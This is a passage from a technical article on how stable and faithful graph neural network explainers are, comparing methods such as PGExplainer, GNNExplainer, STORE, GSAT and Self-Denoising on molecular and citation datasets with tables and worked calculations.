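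A boundary that separates hundreds of mutagens from other molecules is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one molecule, so the resulting rule should be more robust. But RCExplainer uses these boundaries only during training. When it explains a new molecule, its scores still change with the embeddings, subject to the same kind of Lipschitz bound as PGExplainer's.

(RCExplainer is easy to confuse with RC-Explainer, which Qiu and colleagues list as a reinforcement-learning method that builds explanations by adding or removing nodes and edges.)

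### Explainers that encode the graph themselves

PAGE, the method of Qiu and colleagues, doesn't use the embeddings of the GNN it explains. It has its own encoder, a two-layer graph convolutional network that turns each node into a short vector. PAGE keeps the part of the vector that should carry the information relevant to the prediction, discards the rest, and scores an edge by multiplying the remaining vectors of its end nodes:

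$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sigma(z_i \cdot z_j)$$

Two earlier methods, Gem and OrphicX, also train autoencoders to produce explanations. Gem removes edges one at a time to measure each one's contribution to the prediction, then trains its autoencoder to reproduce the edges that mattered. Qiu and colleagues object that this assumes the edges act independently. OrphicX avoids this assumption by looking for causes among the encoder's features, but it estimates their effects from only five sampled nodes per graph. PAGE replaces this sampling with a discriminator, a small network that learns to predict the GNN's output from the retained features. A second stage of training freezes the discriminator and uses it only to guide the encoder.

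Here training fixes the encoder as well as the rule for scoring edges. Changes to the input affect the score through the product $z_i \cdot z_j$, which has no single Lipschitz constant:

$$|z'_i \cdot z'_j - z_i \cdot z_j| \le \lVert z'_i \rVert\, \lVert z'_j - z_j \rVert + \lVert z_j \rVert\, \lVert z'_i - z_i \rVert$$

The same small change can move the score more when the vectors are longer. If all these vectors have length 3 and each end node's vector moves by 0.1, the product can change by 0.6.

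PAGE's encoder has only two layers, so changes much more than two bonds away can't affect its scores, even if they affect the output of a GNN with three or more layers. This makes the scores stable, but the GNN's behaviour influences them only through what the encoder learned in training.

### Surrogates trained on half-edges

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, show that fractional edge weights can make a GNN misclassify a graph. They used BA-2motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes. The GNN classified one of these graphs correctly in its original form, but misclassified it after they set the weights of the pattern's edges to 0.9 and those of all other edges to 0.3, as an explainer might.

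Their method, STORE, replaces the GNN with a surrogate that can handle fractional edges, and explains the surrogate instead:

1. Train an explainer such as PGExplainer on the original GNN and mark a generous share of each graph's edges.
2. Make a weighted copy of each graph. Marked edges get random weights around a higher mean and the others around a lower mean, all between 0 and 1.
3. Train a surrogate GNN on the original and weighted graphs together.
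4. Train the explainer again on the surrogate, mark fewer edges, and repeat, usually no more than three times.

The mean weights of marked and unmarked edges differ by a chosen amount $\Delta\mu$, and the standard deviation is small enough that a marked edge gets a lower weight than an unmarked one only about once in a thousand draws. For $\Delta\mu = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.11 and the means are roughly 0.75 for marked edges and 0.25 for unmarked ones.

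Chen and colleagues trained both the GNN and the explainer afresh with ten seeds, and measured how well the scores separated known patterns from the rest of the graph. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGExplainer with STORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-2motifs | 0.515 ± 0.107 | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.758 ± 0.232 |
| MUTAG | 0.707 ± 0.086 | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.774 ± 0.189 |
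| Benzene | 0.604 ± 0.029 | 0.541 ± 0.204 | 0.662 ± 0.152 |
| Alkane carbonyl | 0.650 ± 0.042 | 0.778 ± 0.237 | 0.801 ± 0.227 |
| Fluoride carbonyl | 0.640 ± 0.018 | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.802 ± 0.020 |

STORE raised PGExplainer's average score and reduced its spread on every dataset, but other explainers didn't always improve. For example, GNNExplainer's score on Benzene fell slightly.

The spread of PGExplainer without STORE is striking. On BA-2motifs, a mean of 0.672 with a standard deviation of 0.326 is only possible if at least one run scored below 0.5, which means that it tended to rank the pattern's edges below the others. This is the risk of a shared rule. If GNNExplainer gets a bad start, one explanation suffers, but if PGExplainer learns a bad rule, it applies that rule to every graph. Such a rule could still be perfectly stable under small changes to the input. (The GNN also differed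 between runs, so not all of the spread is due to the explainer.)

These experiments measure accuracy across seeds, and don't show whether STORE makes explanations more stable when the input changes. The improvement also depends on which edges the first explainer marked. When Chen and colleagues assigned random weights without regard to the marked edges, PGExplainer did worse than with no surrogate on the three datasets they tried. Training on fractional edges therefore helps only if their weights lead the surrogate to rely on the edges already marked, which could entrench an early mistake.

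A deeper question is whether the surrogate's explanations apply to the original GNN. The surrogate learns from the graphs' true labels, so it could reach the same accuracy by a different route. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that both models have the same explanation almost surely as their error rates approach the lowest possible. The proof assumes that each prediction has a unique explanation, and that an explanation doesn't change when the graph around it grows:

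$$\text{if } \Psi(g) \subseteq g', \text{ then } \Psi(g') = \Psi(g)$$

where $\Psi(g)$ is now the explanation of graph $g$. In other words, they assume a strong form of stability.

This assumption fails when a molecule has two NO2 groups and either one is sufficient for the prediction. If a molecule has only group A, its explanation is A, and adding group B should not change that. Likewise, if a molecule has only B, its explanation should still be B after A is added. Both additions can produce the same molecule, which would then need two different explanations. The proof therefore doesn't cover GNNs for which either of two groups is sufficient, which is a realistic case for mutagenicity.

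On MUTAG, Chen and colleagues found that the original GNN stayed accurate when the known pattern's edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones, which suggests that it relied partly on the background. The surrogate was accurate across a broader range of weights, especially when the pattern's edges dominated. They see this as an improvement, and they report further checks in which the surrogate preserved the original's predictions and explanations. But if the original GNN did use the background, an explanation that leaves it out makes that GNN look better than it is.

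### One mask for every input

The most extreme form of sharing is to learn one score for each edge and use it for every input. The scores no longer depend on embeddings, so any two inputs get the same explanation, with a Jaccard similarity of 1.

Sharing one mask across graphs requires their nodes to correspond, which the atoms of different molecules don't. Brain networks do have matched nodes if researchers divide every brain into the same anatomical regions. IBGNN, a GNN for diagnosing brain disorders, learns one edge mask for all the people in a dataset. GNN-SubNet adapts GNNExplainer to learn one node mask across patients. Each patient has the same network of interacting proteins but different molecular measurements at the nodes.

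A shared mask is better for studying a disease than for studying an individual patient. Suppose the GNN detects a disease by connection A in half the patients and by connection B in the other half. A shared mask limited to one connection is sufficient for only half the patients, while one that includes both is sufficient for everyone but marks an irrelevant connection in each patient.

Perfect stability is also not evidence of quality here, because reusing a single random mask would give perfectly stable explanations too. A better test is to relearn the mask with a different seed or sample of patients. If A and B usually occur together, one run might select A and the next B. The same ambiguity arises when GNNExplainer explains a single molecule.

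IBGNN also continues to train its classifier on the masked brain networks. The mask then influences the predictions it is supposed to explain, so the explanation is no longer purely post-hoc.

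## Building the explanation into the model

A self-interpretable GNN first selects a subgraph and then predicts from it, so the explanation is part of the model. Kosan and colleagues recommend moving toward such models. In their benchmark, explanations changed when they added a little noise to the graphs, and GNNs retrained without the edges marked as important often still predicted well. They think both problems probably come from explaining a GNN only after training. The explainer then has no information about how the GNN would behave on altered inputs or with other random seeds, and training the two together might provide it.

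This is a conjecture, since the explainers in their main comparisons are all post-hoc. The reason they give is also too strong. A post-hoc explainer can run the GNN on any number of altered graphs, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both run it on masked graphs. Neither their objectives nor the usual objective for joint training rewards keeping the explanation the same when the graph changes.

Two other arguments for joint training are stronger. If the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, the selection limits what the model can use. The model also trains on masked graphs, so partially masked bonds and fragments should be less out of distribution for it than for a GNN trained only on whole molecules.

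### Selecting a subgraph and predicting from it

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, by Tai, Liu and colleagues, gives a general objective for these models:

$$\max_{G_S}\; I(G_S; Y) - \beta R(G_S)$$

$I$ is mutual information, and $Y$ is the true label of the graph (in GNNExplainer's objective, $Y$ was the GNN's prediction). The first term rewards a subgraph that carries information about the label. $R$ is a conciseness penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In practice, training minimises the classifier's cross-entropy instead of computing the mutual information. For a molecule, a typical model works like this:

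1. A GNN encoder computes an embedding for every atom from the whole molecule.
2. A small neural network scores each bond from the embeddings of its two atoms, as in PGExplainer.
3. The same encoder runs again on the molecule with each bond multiplied by its score.
4. The model pools the new embeddings into one vector and classifies it.

Training adjusts the encoder, the scorer and the classifier together. It usually samples random edge weights based on the scores, while the trained model uses the scores themselves as the weights.

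The methods differ mainly in their penalty. GAT, which scores edges by attention, has none. SMGNN penalises the average edge score. CAL, a causal method, trains the unselected part of the graph to be uninformative about the label and swaps in unselected parts from other graphs. But the trained CAL model predicts from the full graph, so its explanation doesn't limit which parts of the graph it uses.

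GSAT penalises information instead of size. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(P(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and $Q$ is a fixed distribution in which every edge is present with some probability $r$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's edge probabilities depart from $Q$. For one edge with score $m$, it is

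$$m \log\frac{m}{r} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the penalty is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 0.37 for a score of 0.9 or 0.1. An edge with a score of 0.5 is missing from half the sampled graphs, whatever the molecule, so the classifier learns not to depend on it. GSAT limits information by adding noise, so an irrelevant edge should end up with a score near $r$ rather than near 0.

A short calculation shows what $\beta$ does. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an edge's presence lowers the cross-entropy. If the classifier and all other edges stay fixed and $r = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at

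$$m^* = \sigma(\Delta / \beta)$$

| Edge (invented values) | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential, $\Delta = 2$ | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Barely useful, $\Delta = 0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Useless, $\Delta = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a weak penalty, a bond that barely helps scores almost as high as an essential one. With a very strong penalty, the model drops even the essential bond. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), a useless bond's score doesn't affect the loss, so that score can depend on the random initialization.

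### Redundant edges and the explanation ensemble

Tai and colleagues found that self-interpretable GNNs trained from different random seeds give different explanations. They trace this to redundancy, which occurs when a weak conciseness penalty leaves unnecessary edges in the explanation. Two runs can both mark the NO2 group and still mark different bonds elsewhere in the molecule.

Tai, Liu and colleagues summarise two reasons why the penalty ends up too weak. Graphs in one dataset differ, so a single penalty presumably can't suit both a molecule with one NO2 group and a molecule with three. Researchers also tend to choose $\beta$ by validation accuracy, which a few unnecessary edges may not reduce.

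Comparing GAT with SMGNN is a fairly clean test of the size penalty, because SMGNN's loss is GAT's loss plus that penalty. The researchers trained ten models of each kind and measured how well the edge scores separated the known explanation from the rest of the graph (50 is chance level and 100 is perfect). On Mutagenicity, GAT scored 91.7 with a standard deviation of 6.0, and SMGNN scored 98.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. GAT's predictive accuracy varied by only 0.8 points between runs, so its explanations varied much more than its predictions. But on Benzene, another set of molecules, the penalty made little difference, with GAT scoring 83.5 and SMGNN 84.4, and similar spreads. Weak penalties are therefore a plausible cause of the variation, but probably not the only one.

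Some disagreement between seeds may also arise because the classifier itself changes, so two different explanations can each be correct for their own model. If PGExplainer gives two different explanations of one fixed GNN, a change in the classifier can't account for the difference.

Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is hard to eliminate and propose an explanation ensemble, which combines the explanations of several separately trained models. Suppose the combination is an average, and each model gives an irrelevant bond a score of 0.9 one time in five and 0.1 otherwise. A single model then scores, on average, two out of ten such bonds at 0.9, as high as the NO2 group. With five independent models, the average reaches 0.9 only if all five give the bond that score, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five models tend to give the carbon ring a high score, its average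 will also tend to be high.

Five models also take about five times as much computation as one. It is unclear which model's prediction the combined explanation describes. If three models rely on one NO2 group and two rely on another, the averaged explanation gives some importance to both groups, which doesn't match any of the five models.

### Explaining the explanation again

Disagreement can appear within a single model too. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, apply a trained model to a graph, feed the resulting explanation back into the model and check whether the second explanation matches the first. Writing $h$ for the part of the model that selects the explanation, self-consistency means

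$$h(G) = h(G_S), \qquad G_S = h(G)$$

The researchers tested SMGNN and GSAT on four datasets with known explanations: BA-2Motifs (artificial graphs with a planted house or ring) and the molecular datasets 3MR, Benzene and Mutagenicity. The two explanations differed mainly on edges annotated as unimportant. This resembles the redundancy between seeds, and the researchers suggest that fixing one problem could reduce the other.

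Tai and colleagues also connect self-consistency to faithfulness, which means that the model makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole graph. On their project page, they say that faithfulness implies self-consistency, but that isn't true in general. If the first pass marks an NO2 group and a ring, and the second pass marks only the NO2 group, both passes can still predict "mutagenic", so an explanation can be faithful without being self-consistent.

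Fine-tuning for self-consistency needs the opposite implication, and that one does hold in a simple case. If both passes produce the same mask and the model applies it to the original graph each time, the classifier receives the same input twice and must give the same answer. (If the second mask multiplies the first, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the guarantee requires scores of exactly 0 or 1.)

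The method itself is simple. Tai and colleagues train the model as usual, freeze the encoder, and then fine-tune the scorer and the classifier with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SC} = \big|G_S^{(1)} - G_S^{(2)}\big|$$

This loss has an easy but useless solution. A model that gives every edge a score of 1 reproduces its explanation perfectly. Something close to this happened when Tai, Liu and colleagues compared methods on Mutagenicity:

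| Model | Match with known explanation | Predictions that changed on the explanation | Average edge score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 91.7 | 0.37% | 0.89 |
| GAT, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| SMGNN | 98.1 | 1.72% | 0.20 |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned | 98.3 | 0.61% | 0.10 |
| GSAT | 99.0 | 1.11% | 0.44 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 99.4 | 0.17% | 0.47 |

The fine-tuned GAT never changed its prediction, because its "explanation" was almost the entire molecule, and its match with the known explanation fell by ten points. Adding a size penalty brought the match up to 98.3. (This also turns GAT's loss into SMGNN's, and the published results for the two are identical.)

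With a penalty in place, fine-tuning seems to help. On Benzene, it raised SMGNN's match from 84.4 to 90.1 and GSAT's from 90.7 to 92.8. For seed stability, Tai and colleagues show one example where the explanations of five separately trained SMGNN models agree more after fine-tuning. Papernotes' *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, an unofficial summary of the paper, gives figures for whole datasets. They appear to be structural Hamming distances between explanations from different seeds, so lower is better. Fine-tuning reduced SMGNN's distance from 10.44 to 3.48 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.06 to 7.19 on Benzene and from 12.65 to 2.51 on Mutagenicity, and GSAT's distance also fell on all three. A low distance isn't enough on its own, though, since the fine-tuned GAT that marked almost every bond on Mutagenicity had a distance of only 0.04.

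*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that feeding an interpretable model's explanations back into it over repeated passes improved classification accuracy, especially where misleading patterns strongly correlated with the class. Fine-tuning the model to keep its explanations stable between passes then made them match the known patterns more closely.

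### Why the second explanation differs

The model's weights are the same in both passes, so the difference must come from the input. Masking removes or weakens messages between atoms, which changes the embeddings and therefore the edge scores. In the simplified GNN that only adds vectors, the nitrogen of an NO2 group has the vector (4, 4, 4) after two layers, with entries for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. If the explanation keeps only the NO2 group and its bond to the ring, the carbon attached to the group loses its two ring neighbours, and the nitrogen's vector becomes (2, 4, 4). The score may change if the scorer uses the carbon entry, but it stays the same if the scorer uses only the nitrogen and oxygen entries.

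Tai, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that there are three kinds of edges:

- Positive-signal edges have a property that the model treats as important, so their scores stay high in both passes.
- Negative-signal edges have a property that the model treats as unimportant, so their scores stay low.
- Context-driven edges have neither, and their scores depend mostly on the surrounding edges.

They tested this on SMGNN and BA-2Motifs by comparing the change in each edge's score with the average change in its neighbouring edges' scores. When $\beta$ was small, the two changes were moderately correlated for unimportant edges, while important edges stayed largely stable. The correlation for important edges rose with $\beta$, and at $\beta = 1$ it could exceed the correlation for unimportant ones.

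Accuracy also fell as the penalty grew, from about 95–97% of graphs classified correctly with weaker penalties to about 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% at $\beta = 1$. Strengthening the penalty to reduce redundancy can therefore lower accuracy, because beyond some point the model starts to lose edges it needs.

These results fit the hypothesis but could have other causes. Neighbouring edges share an atom, and the scorer uses that atom's embedding for both, so their scores should tend to move together whether or not the hypothesis is true. Important edges might also be stable because the first explanation keeps their neighbours. In BA-2Motifs, the edges of a planted house are next to one another, so an explanation that marks the house leaves most of their surroundings intact. Tai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three kinds from behaviour and that their analysis isn't a rigorous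 causal proof.

Their theoretical support is also weak. They model the penalty as a budget for the sum of all edge scores. They prove that the explanation stays within budget with probability at least $q$ if the budget covers the average score of each kind of edge, plus a safety margin of $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}/2$ for every context-driven edge. If context-driven edges score 0.5 on average and $q$ is also 0.5, the margin is 0.5, so the budget must allow the maximum score of 1 for every context-driven edge. No theorem is needed to show that the explanation stays within a budget that large, and a higher $q$ requires an even larger one.

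### Self-Denoising

If unimportant edges are the ones whose scores change, a second pass can help to find them. Self-Denoising, the correction that Tai, Liu and colleagues propose, lowers each edge's score according to how much it changed:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\, m^{(1)}\big), \qquad \Delta s = \big|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\big|$$

$m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the scores from the two passes, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a ring bond scores 0.80 in the first pass and 0.40 in the second, and $\eta = 0.5$:

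1. The change is $\Delta s = 0.80 - 0.40 = 0.40$.
2. The factor is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.80$.
3. The corrected score is $0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$.

If the carbon–nitrogen bond scores 0.70 and then 0.68, its corrected score is 0.693, which moves it from below the ring bond to above it. Any $\eta$ above about 0.33 reverses the order in this example. But a ring bond that scored 0.80 in both passes would keep its score, however irrelevant it was.

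A larger correction also makes the masked graph less like the graphs the classifier was trained on. For two classes, the researchers prove that the expected probability over randomly sampled masks changes by at most $\eta \sum m^{(1)} \Delta s$. The two bonds in the example contribute 0.17 to this bound.

Self-Denoising takes 4–6% more time than the original model. With GIN, a common GNN architecture, as the encoder, it improved the match with known explanations for all four methods on all four datasets. The largest gain was for GAT on Benzene, from 83.5 to 87.4. Many gains were much smaller, partly because several models already scored above 98. With two other encoders, GSAT's match on BA-2Motifs fell by less than 0.05. Applying Self-Denoising before combining several models generally worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

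To choose $\eta$, the researchers fine-tune the classifier on corrected explanations for ten passes over the training data and check its accuracy on validation data. They report that 0.5 and 1 are reasonable defaults.

After the correction, the explanation is no longer fully built into the model. The model used the original scores to make its prediction, so the corrected scores are a later estimate of which edges mattered. Running the classifier on the corrected graph makes the explanation part of the prediction again, but the new prediction may differ from the first, and fine-tuning the classifier changes the model itself.

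### Applying these findings to post-hoc explainers

PGExplainer scores edges in much the same way as these models, and its size penalty can also be too weak to exclude redundant edges. Those edges are a plausible reason its explanations vary between seeds. An ensemble of several PGExplainers would be easy to build for one fixed GNN.

Self-Denoising should also be possible with PGExplainer, by running the GNN on the masked graph to compute new embeddings and then using them to score the edges again. However, unlike a self-interpretable GNN, an ordinary GNN isn't trained on masked graphs. A large change in an edge's score might therefore mean that the masked graph differs from the GNN's training data, rather than that the edge is unimportant. With GNNExplainer, the change would also include the variation in scores between random seeds.

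None of these experiments tests stability in the strict sense. Feeding an explanation back into the model can weaken most of a graph's edges at once, a far larger change than adding a single bond. A model could reproduce its own explanation perfectly and still give a different one after a single bond is added. Researchers could test what Kosan and colleagues proposed by comparing a jointly trained model with one of the same architecture whose GNN was trained first and then frozen. One candidate for this comparison is the graph information bottleneck (GIB), which generates a compressed subgraph and predicts from it alone. According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022), GIB can also produce post-hoc explanations for GNNs that are already trained.

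### The cost of replacing the model

A chemist who wants to know why an existing GNN flagged a molecule as mutagenic can't find out by training a new self-interpretable one, because the new model may rely on different edges even if it makes the same prediction. Joint training is therefore an option only for someone who is free to choose the model and has the resources to train and validate a new one.

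Conciseness can also reduce accuracy. On Mutagenicity, GAT classified 93.0% of molecules correctly, compared with 89.5% for SMGNN, which adds the size penalty. Fine-tuning SMGNN for self-consistency raised its accuracy to 91.2%, recovering about half of the difference.

In return, the user doesn't necessarily get a faithful explanation. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues examined several such models in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), using different measures of faithfulness, and found limitations in both the models and the measures. In experiments by Tai, Liu and colleagues on BA-2Motifs, SMGNN with a GraphSAGE encoder separated the planted pattern from the background almost perfectly, scoring 99.7. Yet when the researchers applied the model to its own explanations, its prediction changed for 28% of the graphs, compared with only 0.5% with the GIN encoder. GSAT stayed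 below 2% with both encoders, so the problem depends on the combination of method and architecture. Unfamiliar edge weights may account for some of these changes, but a user would still have to check each new model before trusting its explanations.

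## Whether trained explainers really vary less

Two benchmarks appear to disagree. Kosan and colleagues added random edges to graphs and found that explainers trained on many graphs kept more of their original explanations than per-graph methods did. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju perturbed single nodes and found almost no difference between PGExplainer, which is trained, and GNNExplainer, which isn't. On their graph of credit card customers, the average distance between explanations before and after the perturbation was 0.364 for PGExplainer, 0.375 for GNNExplainer and 0.376 for randomly chosen edges.

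The two experiments differ in task, perturbation, explanation size and similarity measure, so both results could be right. But some oddities in their published numbers matter more than any of these differences.

### Adding random edges

Kosan and colleagues used GNNs that classify whole graphs and compared the highest-scoring edges before and after by Jaccard similarity. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which are both per-graph methods. CF² can also search for edges whose removal flips the prediction, but here it was used only to find edges that preserve it. A third trained explainer, TAGExplainer, was less stable than RCExplainer and PGExplainer. It learns partly without reference to the GNN's task, so training on many graphs doesn't seem to be enough to make an explainer stable.

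They got a similar result when they altered node features instead of edges, perturbing between 10% and 50% of the nodes. In a protein dataset with continuous features, they shifted each feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. In datasets with discrete features, they replaced a node's feature with a random one. GNNExplainer was the least stable method on both datasets they reported, while PGExplainer was more stable than most.

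They suggest that per-graph methods do worse because they can't generalise to unseen data. This is strange, because GNNExplainer fits a new mask to the altered graph and so doesn't need to generalise. They also credit PGExplainer's assumption that edges enter the explanation independently, but GNNExplainer also scores each edge separately.

A simpler explanation is that GNNExplainer restarts from random values and a trained PGExplainer doesn't. Even if an added edge had no effect, GNNExplainer would score only about 0.47 on Mutagenicity, the similarity between its explanations from different seeds, unless the runs shared a random start. PGExplainer would score 1 if its weights were fixed. In a related experiment on edits that flip the prediction, Kosan and colleagues say they reused explainers trained on the unaltered graphs but refitted CF² to the noisy ones.

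This is an advantage of trained explainers for someone who just wants the same explanation twice, but it isn't evidence that per-graph explanations react more strongly to the extra edge.

The trained explainers also had an advantage because most of the original graphs were in their training data. Kosan and colleagues trained them on 80% of each dataset and computed the main results on the whole dataset. Sufficiency results were similar when computed on the held-out graphs alone. The same may be true of stability, but the main comparison doesn't establish it.

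### Retraining with another seed

Kosan and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed separately. They ran three instances of each explainer on the same GNN, each with a different seed, and compared explanations of 10 edges. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over the three pairs of instances. The chance levels are based on the average graph size and are probably too low, perhaps by a lot for the AIDS dataset.

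| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance | RCExplainer | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | CF² | GNNExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 20 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
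| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

RCExplainer is the most stable on five of the six datasets. GNNExplainer is the least stable on five, but on MUTAG it is more stable than both PGExplainer and TAGExplainer. Training alone does not determine stability. CF² fits every graph separately, yet it is clearly more stable than the trained PGExplainer on MUTAG and Mutagenicity and about level with it on AIDS and NCI1. PGExplainer is more stable than CF² by a large margin on IMDB-B and a smaller one on Proteins.

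The individual comparisons are more informative than the averages. CF² scored 0.77 for all three pairs of seeds on Mutagenicity. TAGExplainer scored 0.36, 0.43 and 0.72 on MUTAG, and RCExplainer scored 0.71, 0.71 and 0.94 on NCI1. For both TAGExplainer and RCExplainer, the second and third instances agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the first.

This is expected from how the methods use randomness. A per-graph method draws new starting values for each of thousands of graphs, so good and bad draws average out and any two runs agree about equally well. A trained explainer uses one set of starting values for the whole dataset, so a bad set affects every explanation. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens. In ten-seed experiments by Chen and colleagues, PGExplainer's accuracy on one artificial dataset had a standard deviation of 0.326, so bad runs may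 not be rare, although the GNN also changed between those runs.

The AIDS row is hard to interpret because GNNExplainer's 0.80 might be no better than chance, even though the formula puts chance at 0.45. If three quarters of the molecules had exactly 10 edges, which leaves only one possible explanation, and the rest had 34, the average would still be 16, but random selections would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.79. This distribution is invented, but it shows how far off the formula can be.

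Counterfactual explanations, which are sets of edits that flip the prediction, had the highest seed scores in the benchmark, but those scores should be read with even more caution. RCExplainer's similarities on Mutagenicity were between 0.96 and 0.98. But Kosan and colleagues compared the edited graphs, not the edits, and RCExplainer typically deleted a single edge. If two runs delete different edges from a 31-edge molecule, the remaining graphs still share 29 of 31 edges, a similarity of 0.94. On Proteins the same calculation gives 0.97, and RCExplainer scored between 0.90 and 0.95, so two runs there may never have deleted the same edge.

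### Changing the GNN

In another test, Kosan and colleagues explained a graph convolutional network and then three other architectures (GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE) on the same data. These are the averages over the three comparisons, again with 10 edges:

| Dataset | RCExplainer | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | CF² | GNNExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDS | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
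| MUTAG | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Proteins | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| IMDB-B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

RCExplainer's agreement across GNNs is lower than in the seed test, falling from 0.88 to 0.40 on Proteins and from 0.73 to 0.30 on IMDB-B. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because two GNNs may rely on different edges. An explainer that ignored the GNN entirely would score 1 on this test.

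GNNExplainer's agreement scores barely fall when two runs use different GNNs instead of the same one. The score is 0.28 in both cases on Proteins and 0.80 in both on AIDS, and it drops from 0.18 to 0.17 on IMDB-B. If GNNExplainer were picking up much that was specific to each GNN, agreement should have fallen noticeably when the GNNs differed.

CF² also has almost exactly the same values as GNNExplainer on AIDS, NCI1 and Proteins. The methods have different loss functions, so this suggests that something about the datasets sets a minimum value. Small graphs would raise that minimum, and so would tied scores if the software breaks ties by the order in which it stores the edges, because that order is the same for every GNN. A less damning possibility is that all the GNNs rely on the same few edges, and GNNExplainer finds those every time and picks the rest at random. A baseline of random 10-edge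 selections would help considerably in distinguishing these explanations.

### Perturbing single nodes

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju mostly studied node classification. They added noise to a node's features, rewired some of its edges, and measured the normalised L1 distance between the explanations before and after. Lower is more stable. German credit, Recidivism and Credit defaulter are graphs of people linked by similarity, and the other three are citation networks:

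| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.270 |
| Recidivism | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.251 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.036 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.381 | 0.125 |
| Cora | 0.196 | 0.377 | 0.372 | 0.600 |
| PubMed | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.367 | 0.742 |

Two random selections of 25% of the edges have an expected distance of 0.375. On the first four datasets, the random baseline matches this value, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are both within about 0.01 of it, so both explainers were about as unstable as random selection.

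The results for Cora and PubMed seem to contradict this, because random edges score only about 0.195 there. The random feature masks help explain why. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju list 13 features per node for Credit defaulter, 18 for Recidivism and 27 for German credit. Taking 25% of each and rounding up gives 4, 5 and 7 features, for which the chance formula predicts distances of 0.426, 0.401 and 0.384. The published values are 0.426, 0.403 and 0.386. On Cora and PubMed, random features scored 0.181 and 0.180, and the formula gives 0.18 for a selection of 10%. So the formula seems to hold for these two datasets too, but with a smaller selection than the 25% the paper states.

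Two explanations that each contain 10% of the edges can't be more than 0.2 apart, but PGExplainer scored 0.372 on Cora, which is close to the chance level for explanations containing 25% of the edges. GNNExplainer is near the 25% chance level on Cora and near the 10% level on PubMed. Different methods appear to have used different selection sizes on the same dataset, in which case their scores on Cora and PubMed aren't comparable.

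GraphMask's 0.600 and 0.742 are impossible even at 25%, where the maximum is 0.5, so its explanations must have changed in size or the normalisation was different. Tied scores could explain integrated gradients' 0.894 on Cora, though this is a guess about the code. Cora's features record which of 1,433 words a paper contains, so most of them are zero, and with a baseline of zeros every absent word gets an attribution of exactly 0. If the software keeps every feature that scores at least as high as the cut-off, and the cut-off is 0, it keeps nearly all of them. Noise then gives more features non-zero values, which raises the cut-off above 0 and leaves only 10% of the features. The distance between those two masks would be about 0.9, close to the reported score.

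### GraphMask's stability

GraphMask, a trained explainer, was ten times as stable as PGExplainer on the Credit defaulter dataset. It was also the most faithful method on that dataset. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju measure unfaithfulness as the average difference between the GNN's output probabilities with and without the mask, which was 0.012 for GraphMask and 0.020 for random edges.

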